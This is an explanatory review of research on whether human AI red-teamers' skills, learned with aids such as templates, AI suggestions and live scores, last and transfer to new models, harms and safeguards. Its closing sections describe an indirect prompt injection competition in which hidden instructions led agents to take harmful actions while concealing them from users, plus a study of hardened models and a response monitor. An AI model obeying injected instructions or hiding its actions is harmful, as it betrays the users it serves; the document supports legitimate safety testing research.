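# Do red-teaming skills learned with aids last and transfer to new AI models?

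## Red teaming, training aids and what it means for a skill to transfer

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately probing it for harmful or unintended behavior so that its developers can fix the problems. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modeled the behavior of the Soviet Union. In computer security, red teaming means mapping a system's weaknesses as an adversary would see them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), who give this history in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that AI companies' testers included specialists in fields such as law or medicine, crowdworkers, visitors to a live event, and sometimes other language models.

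Companies often give human red teamers aids, such as a list of harms to look for, examples of earlier successes, or a tool that suggests what to type next. These aids may help a newcomer find more failures in an afternoon than she would have found alone. Whether a company gets value for money from training her depends partly on whether she can still find failures without the aids, six months later, or in a different model.

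### What happens in a session

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of session in detail. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group that faces prejudice there, and asked them to test chatbots for stereotypes about people like themselves. A 20-minute introduction covered bias in AI, the method of red teaming, how to keep a log, and a set of optional prompt templates. Participants then had 45 minutes to work, with the chatbot and a record sheet side by side on the screen. They started a conversation with a stereotype in mind, read the reply, adjusted their approach, and tried again. Attempts took 6.7 exchanges on average and 26 at most. Afterwards, participants saved the transcript, rated how clearly the model had broken the rule, named the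 stereotype, and gave a reason for the rating. Most people got stuck at first and improved noticeably after their first success.

Sessions inside companies follow the same outline on a larger scale. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company's instructions may describe the model, its existing safeguards, the interface, the highest-priority risk areas and the format for recording results. Some campaigns let red teamers explore freely, while others assign a domain and a kind of attacker to imagine.

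Red teaming is a skill with several parts. A red teamer has to think of a situation in which the system might fail, put it into words, read the reply for signs of what to change, and recognize harm when it appears. An aid can take over one of these tasks and leave the rest to the red teamer, which is one reason there is no single answer to whether the skill lasts.

### Attack success rate

The usual score for this work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behavior the red teamer wanted. Kim and colleagues' participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were too ambiguous to call. Their success rate was 63 percent (52/82), but with no change in their skill it rises to 76 percent (52/68) if the ambiguous attempts are dropped and to 80 percent (66/82) if they are counted as successes.

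That is a small instance of a general problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare success rates that do not measure the same thing. One culprit is the number of tries. Many studies count goals rather than individual attempts, and credit a goal as met if any try at it works. Suppose each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is then

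1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 10 percent chance of success, a red teamer who gets one try per goal will score about 10 percent, and one who gets ten tries will score about 65 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that used a single response per goal for one method and the best of 392 responses for the other. With 392 tries, a 1 percent chance of success on each try gives about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

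Another culprit is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. The rate one should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In a worked example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured rates are 60 and 46 percent, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on the two systems. This is a problem for tracking a red teamer over time, because a fall from 60 to 46 percent when she moves to a new model would look like a loss of skill but could come entirely from the judge.

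Red-teaming results also depend on the difficulty of the target, meaning the particular model, harm category and safeguards under test. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for a fixed set of 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, produced a violation 44 percent of the time, while the two best closed models stayed under 1 percent. Because the prompts were fixed, the gap cannot reflect a difference in the skill that went into writing them.

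A success rate also misses much of a red team's purpose, because it gives a trivial finding the same weight as a serious one and a repeat of a known failure the same weight as a new one. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, testers under a time limit kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, which would have given them a high success rate. What counts as a success also depends on the testers' aims. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports, from practitioners' accounts, that these aims shape the prompts they collect, and that the prompts in turn shape the threshold they apply.

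### Aids, scaffolds and job aids

Instructions are the most common aid and the easiest to overlook. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them with human testers. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some gave criteria for each kind of harm, while others never explained what would count as harmful. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

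Risk categories show a red teamer where to look. OpenAI pairs each testing area with starter questions, such as whether a model shows bias when an employer uses it in hiring. Worked examples and templates show what a successful attempt looks like or give the red teamer a frame to fill in. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study found the templates useful for building intuition but wanted examples closer to their own subject. A persona is a character sketch that gives the red teamer a point of view to write from. AI suggestions are rewrites or new prompts from a language model. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that combines personas with AI suggestions. A live score shows how close each attempt came to succeeding.

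Feffer and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation that bears on whether such aids raise the success rate while they are in use, though the red teamer was an AI model. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people, varied the harm that each one named, and gave the results to the same attacking model. Across 20,812 attempts, the model succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. It succeeded less often with explicit definitions of harm (15.1 percent) than without them (18.7 percent). Each original set either had examples or lacked them, so other differences between the five may explain part of the gap. The model also read its instructions afresh each time and had nothing to retain, so the simulation doesn't show how aids affect a person's skill.

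For a person, it matters whether the aid is a scaffold or a job aid. A scaffold is temporary support that helps someone do a task she could not yet do as well alone. The trainer plans to remove it, often step by step as she improves, which is called fading. A job aid, such as a pilot's checklist, is meant to stay. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a job aid used at Microsoft called PyRIT, an open-source framework that automates parts of the testing. The company's red teamers use it heavily.

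Whether an aid is a scaffold or a job aid depends on how it is meant to be used, so the same object can be either. Kim and colleagues offered their templates as a guide for people new to red teaming. Most participants kept them open in a separate window for the whole 45-minute session, so they used the templates as a job aid, even though the templates look like a scaffold.

What a program should measure depends on whether its aid is a permanent tool or a way to teach. If red teamers will always have PyRIT, their results with PyRIT are the ones that count, and their results without it matter only during outages. If templates are there to teach, the results that count are the ones people get without them. The problem arises when a program has never decided which kind of aid it is offering. It then reports aided performance, the results people get with the aid available, and lets readers assume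 that unaided performance, the results after the aid is removed, would be similar.

### Performance in practice and learning

Psychologists distinguish performance from learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "performance" for what can be observed during or right after practice, which may be temporary, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that supports later use of the skill. *Optimizing Long-Term Retention and Transfer* (National Research Council, 1991), a chapter on training adults, had already drawn this distinction because trainers see performance but are trying to produce learning.

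Learning and better performance can each occur without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1930 experiment in which rats explored a maze daily for 17 days. Some found food at the end every time, and their errors fell steadily. Another group found no food until day 11 and made many errors up to then. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats that had always found food, so they had been learning the maze for ten days even though their scores had improved little.

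The opposite case matters more for training aids. The National Research Council chapter describes a 1979 experiment in which adults learned three patterns for knocking down a row of small barriers by hand as fast as they could. One group practiced each pattern 18 times in a row before starting the next, while the other did the same 54 trials in random order. The random group did worse during practice but better on tests ten minutes and ten days later, so a trainer who relied on practice scores would have chosen the less effective method.

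The chapter reports a similar pattern for feedback. People who got feedback on only some trials, or on fewer and fewer as practice went on, did worse in training than people who got it every time, but did better afterwards. The chapter's explanation is that constant feedback guides people toward the right response but may also lead them to depend on it. This might apply to a red teamer with a live score on her screen, since she doesn't have to learn to judge for herself whether an attempt is getting closer to working.

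This feedback research might not apply to red teaming, because most of it concerned physical movements rather than tasks like writing prompts for a chatbot. It does show that people can have a high success rate during aided practice whether they are learning a lot or very little, so someone has to test for learning separately. It does not show that aids harm red teamers. According to the chapter, organizations are especially prone to mistaking success in practice for learning when the trainers don't see the trainees at work later.

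### Three questions about one red teamer

Suppose a company hires Teresa, a pharmacist, to test a chatbot for dangerous advice about medicines. She has a list of risk categories, six worked examples, a tool that suggests prompts, and a live score. Suppose also that by the end of her first week, she gets the chatbot to give dangerous advice in 30 of 50 attempts, or 60 percent. To know whether she has acquired a lasting skill, we need to ask whether she could still do this if the aids were changed or removed, if time had passed, or if she were testing a different model.

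On the same afternoon, the company closes the tool, takes away the list, the examples and the score, and asks her for 50 more attempts on the same model, with the same harms and the same judge. If she succeeds in 15, down from 30 with the aids, the drop measures how much the aids were contributing that afternoon. She may still have learned a good deal. If she had succeeded in only 5 of 50 attempts before the training, 15 is a real gain. That gain is better evidence of what she learned than the drop is, although a few more hours of practice without any aid might have produced some of it too. A study that doesn't test people unaided at the start cannot measure the gain.

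Teresa goes back to her pharmacy for six months and does no red teaming. Retention is how much of her skill remains after those six months, and skill decay is how much she has lost. When she returns, the company could test her with the aids, to see whether she still uses them well, or without them. A red teamer might pass the first test and fail the second, and the company may not mind if the aids are job aids.

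Retention is hard to observe on its own in red teaming. The National Research Council chapter treats it as a special case of transfer because the later situation never quite matches the training, if only because the learner has changed. The mismatch is likely to be much bigger for Teresa, since the company has probably updated the chatbot while she was away. Unless it kept the old version for testing, her results when she returns will reflect both six months of forgetting and the change in the chatbot.

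Transfer is the use of a skill somewhere other than where one practiced it. *Training Transfer*, a 2022 research summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), calls it near transfer when the new task is very similar to the practiced one and far transfer when it is very different. These are the ends of a scale. A red teamer's new task can differ from the practiced one in at least three ways, and it can be similar in one way but very different in another.

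If the company replaces Teresa's chatbot with a slightly improved version from the same developer, which refuses the same requests and misreads the same questions, her transfer is near. If the new model is far more capable, the transfer may be far. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that larger models can often understand inputs that smaller ones cannot, so an approach that depends on such an ability is worth trying only on a large model. How similar the chatbots look is a poor guide to how far the transfer is, since both may use the same text box. The National Research Council chapter warns that people carry over old habits when two tasks look alike, even if the tasks differ in ways that matter. They can then do worse than if they had started fresh, at least for a while. Swimmers who had learned the butterfly stroke with a breaststroke kick had this trouble when the dolphin kick was introduced.

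The harm category may change. For a pharmacist like Teresa, moving from dangerous doses to dangerous combinations of medicines is a small change, but moving from medicines to stereotypes about job applicants is a large one, even if the model stays the same. She can recognize a wrong dose but may not notice a slight against graduates of a regional university, which is why Kim and colleagues recruited people who had been targets of such slights. Her way of working with the chatbot might transfer even if her ability to recognize harm does not. In Feffer and colleagues' simulation, a typical shift in the harm category changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical shift in the model changed them by about 1.31. The attackers were again AI systems, but the result suggests that a change of category can matter nearly as much as a change of model.

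The safeguards may change too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists several kinds, including model alignment, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. Suppose Teresa practiced on a model whose only protection was its training to refuse. If the developer makes that training somewhat stricter, she faces a harder version of a familiar problem, and the transfer is near. If the developer puts a separate filter between the model and the user, she faces a different kind of problem. The model may produce the dangerous advice without Teresa ever seeing it, so she can no longer use the replies to judge how close she is to getting it. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the related point that applications built on the same model can have very different weaknesses, and that strategies aimed at a bare model may fail against a finished product.

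A new release often changes both the model and the safeguards. If Teresa's success rate then falls from 60 to 20 percent, the drop alone doesn't show which change caused it or whether an expert would have done better. Testing beginners on the new release would help. If they succeed 2 percent of the time, Teresa's 20 percent is a good sign for her training.

*Training Transfer* distinguishes maximum transfer, which people show when someone prompts them to do their best, from typical transfer, which they show over months of ordinary work. A test day measures maximum transfer, so Teresa might do well on it but fall back on whatever is easiest in her daily work.

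### Old prompts and new approaches

The easiest way to attack a new chatbot is very likely to reuse an old prompt. Teresa has kept a file of prompts that worked. When the new chatbot arrives, she pastes in the first one, and it succeeds. The text of the prompt has transferred. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish "direct" attacks, which someone builds on the system under test, from "transfer" attacks, which someone builds on one system and runs on another. Running a transfer attack like Teresa's takes no skill at the moment of use, since a colleague with no training could have pasted the same prompt and had the same success.

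Suppose instead that the old prompt fails. Teresa reads the refusal, guesses what the new model is reacting to, tests the guess with two or three variations, and builds a different approach that works. Her skill transferred even though the prompt did not. A log that records only successes and failures will show one success whether she reused the old prompt or built a new approach. If the company had tested her with only the old file, it would have scored her at zero even though she still had the skill.

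Much real work falls in between. Kim and colleagues saw participants reuse the frame of a successful prompt with new roles or settings. Doing that well on a new model takes some judgment about which part of the prompt made it effective, though less than starting from nothing. Giving Teresa's file to a beginner is one way to separate the file's contribution from hers. If the beginner does as well as she does on the new target, the file explains the result. If Teresa does better, the difference is a fair first estimate of her own contribution.

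The distinction matters because red teamers report what they find so that developers can fix it. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers found a way around the protections on OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, and the company strengthened those protections before release. Such fixes make a red team's old prompts out of date, and this happens sooner when the team does its job well.

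## Short studies of red teamers working with aids

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers were already giving people AI suggestions to help them fool AI models. These people were crowdworkers looking for harmless failures, and the researchers mainly wanted better training data. Later studies came closer to red teaming as companies practice it, though several had very few participants and one had none.

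### Suggested questions for crowdworkers

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions for an AI model that answers questions about a text. A worker read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it, and marked the words that answered each one. In 16 of the experiment's 20 settings, workers also tried to fool the model and earned a bonus for each question it got wrong. The model's mistakes were harmless, but the workers went through much the same cycle as red teamers.

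The aid was a second AI model that suggested questions. Workers could use a suggestion unchanged, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In six settings, the assistant also suggested the answer. The study's main strength is that the researchers assigned its 1,931 workers to settings at random, so differences between the settings are unlikely to reflect who was in them. Other workers checked every question, so nobody got credit for fooling the model being tested with a question that made no sense.

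The table gives the results for six of the 20 settings. The last column shows the typical time workers spent per question that fooled the model, which reflects both their speed and their success.

| Setting | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per fooling question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions, not trying to fool the model | 57.2 seconds | 0.63% | 192 minutes |
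| No suggestions, trying to fool the model | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggestions, trying to fool the model: fastest setting | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 16 minutes |
| Suggestions, trying to fool the model: highest fooling rate | 56.3 seconds | 9.53% | 13 minutes |
| Suggestions, trying to fool the model: slowest setting | 72.1 seconds | 5.20% | 30 minutes |
| Suggestions that the model had trouble with, not trying to fool it | 55.6 seconds | 4.02% | 29 minutes |

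Bartolo and colleagues report that suggestions made people more than 30 percent faster and raised the fooling rate more than fivefold, but no single setting produced both gains. Ordinary question writing, with no attempt to fool the model, took 34 percent less time in the fastest setting, falling from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds. For workers trying to fool the model, the median time fell by as much as 37 percent, from 61.5 seconds without suggestions to 38.5 seconds. In the setting where they were fastest, they fooled the model about three times as often as the baseline. The largest rise in the fooling rate, from 1.86 to 9.53 percent, came in a setting where workers were only about 8 percent faster than the baseline.

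Some of the aids also slowed people down. When the assistant suggested only questions, workers trying to fool the model succeeded more often than the baseline in all nine settings but took longer in six. They were consistently faster only when the assistant also suggested answers. As Bartolo and colleagues point out, the job is then close to checking a ready-made question and answer.

In some settings, the assistant first tried its candidate questions on the target model and then suggested the ones the model answered worst. The last row of the table covers workers who got such suggestions but were not asked to fool the model. They fooled it in 4.02 percent of cases, more than twice the rate of workers who tried to fool it for a bonus but got no suggestions. Most of that success must have come from the assistant, since these workers had no reason to learn which questions the model answered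 badly.

The workers who did earn a bonus may have learned more. By seeing which suggestions fooled the model, they could have noticed what those suggestions had in common and learned to write similar questions themselves. The experiment can't show whether anyone did, because each worker stayed in one setting and nobody who used the assistant later wrote questions without it. The study was meant to improve training data, so it didn't need to test this, but its fivefold gain only shows what workers achieved with the assistant.

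A smaller reason for caution is that the researchers dropped the work of people whose questions failed the check too often, leaving 1,559 workers in the final results. If suggestions made the check easier to pass, the remaining groups would differ slightly from the randomly assigned ones, but that could hardly explain a fivefold difference.

### An audit tool built from experts' habits

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, tested a tool called AdaTest++. Users search for failures in one AI system while a language model proposes test cases, which they can keep, edit or discard. The researchers first watched six specialists look for failures. Each had researched the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. The researchers then turned the specialists' strategies into fill-in templates and put them in a menu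 for less experienced users.

Six people from a large technology company, among them software engineers and project managers, tried the tool in hour-long sessions. They spent the first 20 minutes learning about the task and the tool, including five minutes of supervised practice, and then worked on their own for 30 minutes. Three looked for social bias in a commercial program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and the other three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3.

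Over half an hour, the six participants produced an average of 1.67 tests a minute with the new version of AdaTest. About half of these exposed a failure, which gives 0.83 failures a minute. The study had no control group. Rastogi and colleagues instead compare this rate with earlier user studies, in which people found 0.2 to 0.5 failures a minute with a checklist method and 0.6 to 2 with the original AdaTest. The new rate is above the checklist range and in the lower part of the original AdaTest's range. But the earlier participants were different people testing different systems, and they had an easier job because they started with a specific topic and a set of tests. The comparison therefore can't show that the tool made the six participants better at finding failures than they would have been without it.

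The researchers also recorded where each failure came from. The language model supplied 80 percent of the failures in the bias task and 64 percent in the question-answering task. Participants wrote an average of about six failing tests entirely by themselves in the bias task and seven in the question-answering task, or roughly one every four or five minutes. They would probably have written them faster without the tool, because they spent much of the half hour reading and sorting its suggestions. Still, a program that took the tool away would remove the source of most of the failures these people found.

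Rastogi and colleagues measured experience by years of professional work with AI and by how many queries a person had sent to generative models. Among the three people testing the question-answering bot, those with more experience found more failures, but there was no such pattern among the three looking for bias. One possible reason is that the bias task came with 13 ready-made topics, such as age and body type, so its participants had less need to know where to look. With three people per task, chance explains the difference at least as well. The idea is still worth testing, because a beginner who matches a veteran when given a list of topics may have learned what the veteran knows, or may just be relying on the list.

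### Eleven practitioners and a persona tool

The participants in Deng and colleagues' study of PersonaTeaming were closer to the people a company would actually employ. All 11 worked on evaluating and red teaming generative AI, and the researchers found them through their own professional networks. Each person went through three sessions, thinking aloud throughout:

- 10 minutes without the tool, trying to make three given prompts produce harmful output;
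- 10 minutes with a menu of risk categories and attack styles, from which an AI model generated new versions of a prompt;
- 30 minutes with the full interface, writing personas, reading the prompts that the AI model built from them, and editing those prompts with the help of further suggestions.

An interview of about 10 minutes followed. Everyone did the sessions in the same order because the researchers wanted each session to build on the previous one.

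This order makes the sessions hard to compare. Before using the persona tool, participants had already practiced for 20 minutes and seen many examples of attacks, and they then had three times as long as in either earlier session. Deng and colleagues warn that order and aid changed together, so the data cannot separate their effects. They think the earlier sessions plausibly made people more fluent with the persona tool. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect. They ask for a larger controlled experiment, and for studies that follow practitioners over longer periods or repeated sessions.

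The study includes an unaided session, which many such studies lack. But it came first, so it can only serve as a baseline. Ending with another ten minutes without the tool would have given at least a rough idea of what people had learned.

The main numerical results are from the persona session, where participants who made more edits to their persona-based prompts tended to have more successful attacks (r = 0.79, 95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Participants who wrote more personas tended to have fewer successes (r = −0.68, 95 percent confidence interval −0.91 to −0.14). One participant made nine edits and had four successes, while the participant who wrote the most personas made three edits and had no successes. Deng and colleagues conclude that working further on a prompt seems more productive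 than writing another persona.

That may be good advice, but the correlations could have other explanations. Each edit is another attempt, and more attempts bring more successes even without more skill. People who are close to a success also have more reason to keep editing. And the two results may be the same result, because participants all had a similar number of recorded actions (15 to 21), so anyone who used more of them on personas had fewer left for editing.

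The counts may also be unreliable. The participant with no successes in this analysis edited a prompt and got it to work, according to another part of the paper. With 11 people, reclassifying one could noticeably change a correlation. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and say that most comparisons were underpowered, that they reported only the relationship that held up, and that others should treat it as a hypothesis. Selecting the strongest result from a small study also tends to exaggerate the size of the effect.

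Participants' comments on the suggestions bear more directly on whether a skill might last. After two rounds of suggestions, one participant began using elements of them in their own prompts. Others applied the reasoning behind a suggestion to a situation that the tool had not mentioned. These people seem to have picked up an idea that they could use again without the tool. But several participants valued the suggestions for breaking a repetitive pattern when they had run out of ideas. That kind of help may teach no lasting skill, since a person who gets stuck again next month will need new suggestions. Both observations come from a single session in which the tool was open the whole time.

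The paper also reports large gains in attack success rate, but these come from a fully automated version of the method, in which an AI model, rather than the 11 practitioners, wrote the attacks. Averaged over six target models, the rate rose from 15.3 percent without personas to 25.7 percent with the best persona. With two personas of ordinary users, it fell slightly, to 14.3 and 13.3 percent.

### Instructions tested on AI agents

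The 2026 simulation by Feffer and colleagues, which used only AI agents as attackers, also tested how detailed instructions should be. A language model adapted the five sets of instructions to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks with the 45 resulting versions and got usable results from 20,812. Most of the attacking model's first attempts failed, so an automatic procedure refined them before the researchers counted successes against five target models.

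More detailed instructions did not reliably help the agents. They succeeded 18.3 percent of the time when the instructions named only a broad type of harm, 16.1 percent when they were somewhat more specific, and 17.3 percent when they were very specific. The slight rise between the last two levels came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and threats to people's autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. Agents succeeded least often with medium-length instructions, at 14.9 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for short ones and 19.2 percent for long ones. The researchers varied the level of detail experimentally, but length was a by-product of the texts they started from, so other features of those texts could explain the differences by length. The same patterns appeared when a more capable model carried out the attacks.

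People may well respond differently from the agents. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse with explicit definitions of harm because a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal. A pharmacist like Teresa won't refuse to work because her instructions define dangerous advice, and the definition may help her recognize failures. The researchers say that simulations cannot replace research with people, and they hope theirs will encourage it. Their results are best read as a list of things to vary in a human experiment.

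### Paying red teamers for novelty

The two largest experiments with people on an actual red-teaming task tested a score and a bonus. Walter ran them with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet and describes them in a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026). They recruited 521 people for the first experiment and 554 for the second through an online panel. Each participant had three chats with a small open-weight model, chosen for its loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text. The median participant finished in 34 minutes in the first experiment and 37 in the second.

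The experiments addressed the tendency of red teamers working separately to find the same failures. Everyone saw a live score from 0 to 1 for how harassing each reply was. The researchers randomly chose some participants to see a second live score, for how much the reply differed from those others in their group had already obtained. Their bonus depended on the two scores multiplied together, while the control group's depended on the harassment score alone. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of adding a novelty score and paying for novelty. It can't show the effect of the harassment score, because all participants had that aid.

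In the first experiment, scores were multiplied by a novelty score between 0 and 1, so the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. If the novelty group did badly, low pay might be the reason. The team therefore rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2 in the second experiment, so that the novelty group would earn at least as much as the control group.

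The researchers had predicted that the novelty group would score higher than the control group on their main measure, harassment multiplied by novelty, but it scored lower in both experiments. It averaged 0.072 against the control group's 0.092 in the first experiment, and 0.079 against 0.097 in the second. It scored lower because its participants got replies that were less harassing. Average harassment was 0.160 instead of 0.222 in the first experiment, and 0.187 instead of 0.241 in the second, while average novelty hardly changed. Since better pay did not remove the gap, Walter concludes that people struggled to pursue two goals at once.

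The evidence is stronger for the drop in harassment than for the drop in the combined score. In tests that allow for a difference in either direction, the p-values were 0.005 and 0.016 for harassment, and 0.050 and 0.074 for the combined score. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the bonus had no effect.) It is safe to say that the novelty bonus did not help overall, and it probably hurt.

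The bonus had some of the intended effect. Among replies above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's were significantly more novel in seven of eight comparisons. A company that collects only serious failures might care most about this result. But the novelty group also had more replies below that minimum, so the result leaves out much of the bonus's downside.

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an unfinished draft from the year before, emphasized cost more. In the first experiment, the novelty group produced more novel harassment per unit of bonus money than the control group, partly because the payment formula paid its members less for the same work. In the second experiment, the formula favored the novelty group, and it produced less per unit of bonus money than the control group.

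Participants relied most on approaches that worked less well than several they used less often, even though they saw a live score for each reply. Walter reasonably takes this as a reason to teach people effective methods instead of leaving them to explore, but the experiments did not test any teaching beyond the initial instructions.

The study also found that the better half of the participants produced nearly all of the valuable output. Walter infers that choosing skilled people matters more than designing incentives. But the researchers divided participants by the bonuses they had earned in the same three chats. Someone who got lucky in one chat would count as a strong performer, so the split would show a gap even if everyone were equally skilled. To find out how much of the gap reflected lasting ability, the researchers would have had to invite the same people back and see whether the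 same half did better again.

### Aided gains and the tests that are missing

The results do not show that aids generally make red teamers more successful, even while they are using the aids. The crowdworker experiment is convincing evidence that AI suggestions can produce a large gain on one narrow task, but the novelty score made people worse at getting harmful replies. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 92 self-rated experts and novices working with and without an AI assistant, and found that the assistance made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.1159).

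The aids' effects may have differed because some aids took over more of the work than others. Crowdworkers gained most when the assistant gave them a question and answer that was nearly ready to use. The novelty score did none of the work for them and gave them one more thing to think about. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation. If it is right, the aids with the largest immediate gains would leave people the least to practice, which should worry anyone who uses aids for training.

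*Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) takes this division of labor further, in tests of image-generating models. People write the first prompts, and an automated system expands them using strategies that the researchers identified in 3,748 human-written examples. The expanded sets covered about 20 times as wide a range of places and demographic groups as the originals, and were about as effective. A company may want that, but the gain is in the collection of prompts, and a red teamer could contribute to it for years without getting better at finding failures.

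None of the five studies with human participants retested people after taking away an aid they had been using, brought them back on a later day, or moved them to a different target. They therefore provide no direct evidence on retention or on transfer to new models, harms or safeguards. The simplest of these tests would have taken little extra work. Bartolo and colleagues could have asked some of their workers to write questions for one more passage without the assistant, and compared them with workers who had written the same number of questions without ever having it. A difference between the two groups would have shown what using the assistant taught people beyond ordinary practice.

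The same test would be harder to run today on a well-protected model. Walter's team chose a weak target so that beginners would succeed often enough for differences to show. Against a model that almost never fails, most people would finish a half-hour session with no successes, with or without an aid, and researchers could not tell from the results who had learned a great deal and who had learned nothing.

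## Competition and testing records across models, harms and safeguards

Public competitions and company tests collect far more attempts than a half-hour study can, which helps when successes are rare. Hundreds of people may attack a dozen models for weeks, motivated by prize money. These tests also cover changes of target, which the short studies with people did not. But the organizers mainly want to know how safe the models are, so they usually count successes per model, not per person.

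### The same attack on different models

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week public competition in which 464 people tried these attacks on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3 percent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

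The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, word for word, on all 13 models and two others. How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 44 to 81 percent of reruns on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to beat a well-defended model exploits weaknesses many models share. The evidence for this is limited because only 44 attacks had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. The reruns were also noisy, and attacks often failed the second time even on the model they had originally beaten.

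These rates measure attack transfer, so they can't show whether the people who wrote the attacks could have beaten a new model after their old texts failed. But human skill probably affected the rates earlier, while participants were developing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Suppose someone finds an attack on an easy model and rewords it until it beats a hard one. The record lists the final version as a success against the hard model. If it also works when the researchers rerun it on the easy model, this counts as transfer from the hard model to the easy one, even though the attack was first developed on the easy one. Part of the measured transfer would then reflect the participant's skill at rewording the attack rather than a property of the text.

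Conversely, the competition's original results can overstate how well skill transfers, because a participant who beats several models may have submitted nearly the same text each time. The researchers found one group of 63 almost identical attacks, all from a single participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That participant may have needed great skill to find a text that works so widely, but very little to reuse it.

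The top 50 participants, about 11 percent of the total, accounted for roughly 88 percent of the attempts and roughly 88 percent of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. Their influence is clear, but their skill is less certain. If the same 50 people top both lists, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and stand out mainly for how many attempts they made. They may have chosen harder targets, in which case an ordinary success rate would be impressive.

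There is also no clear sign that participants improved with practice. If they were learning, one would expect successes per attempt to rise, but for each model successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Some learning could still have gone undetected, because participants could move to harder models and scenarios as they got better. For several models, successes did come faster for a while. The researchers think this may be when participants found an effective approach and began to reuse it, so it is again unclear how much of the success came from skill and how much from the reused text.

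### New safeguards

A test at OpenAI comes closer to isolating the effect of a safeguard. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep following higher-ranking instructions, such as those from the company running a service, when a user's message conflicts with them. They then paid 127 remote workers in the United States, whose education ranged from high school to a doctorate, to try to break three targets: the base model, the hardened version with this extra training, and the hardened version with a monitor. The monitor was a second copy of the model that checked each response for violations.

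| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% |

Successful tasks fell from about 98 with the base model to 31 with the hardened one, a drop much too large to be chance. The evidence that the monitor helped further is weaker. Successes fell from about 31 to 19, and a gap that size would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time even if every task were independent. Each worker attempted several tasks, so they weren't independent.

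Guo and colleagues interpret the higher number of attempts on the hardened model as a sign that workers tried harder. If workers stopped once they succeeded, some of the increase would have happened anyway, because more tasks on the base model would have ended early. Workers succeeded less often against the monitored version than against the hardened model alone, yet they also made fewer attempts, which is harder to explain. Perhaps some gave up sooner.

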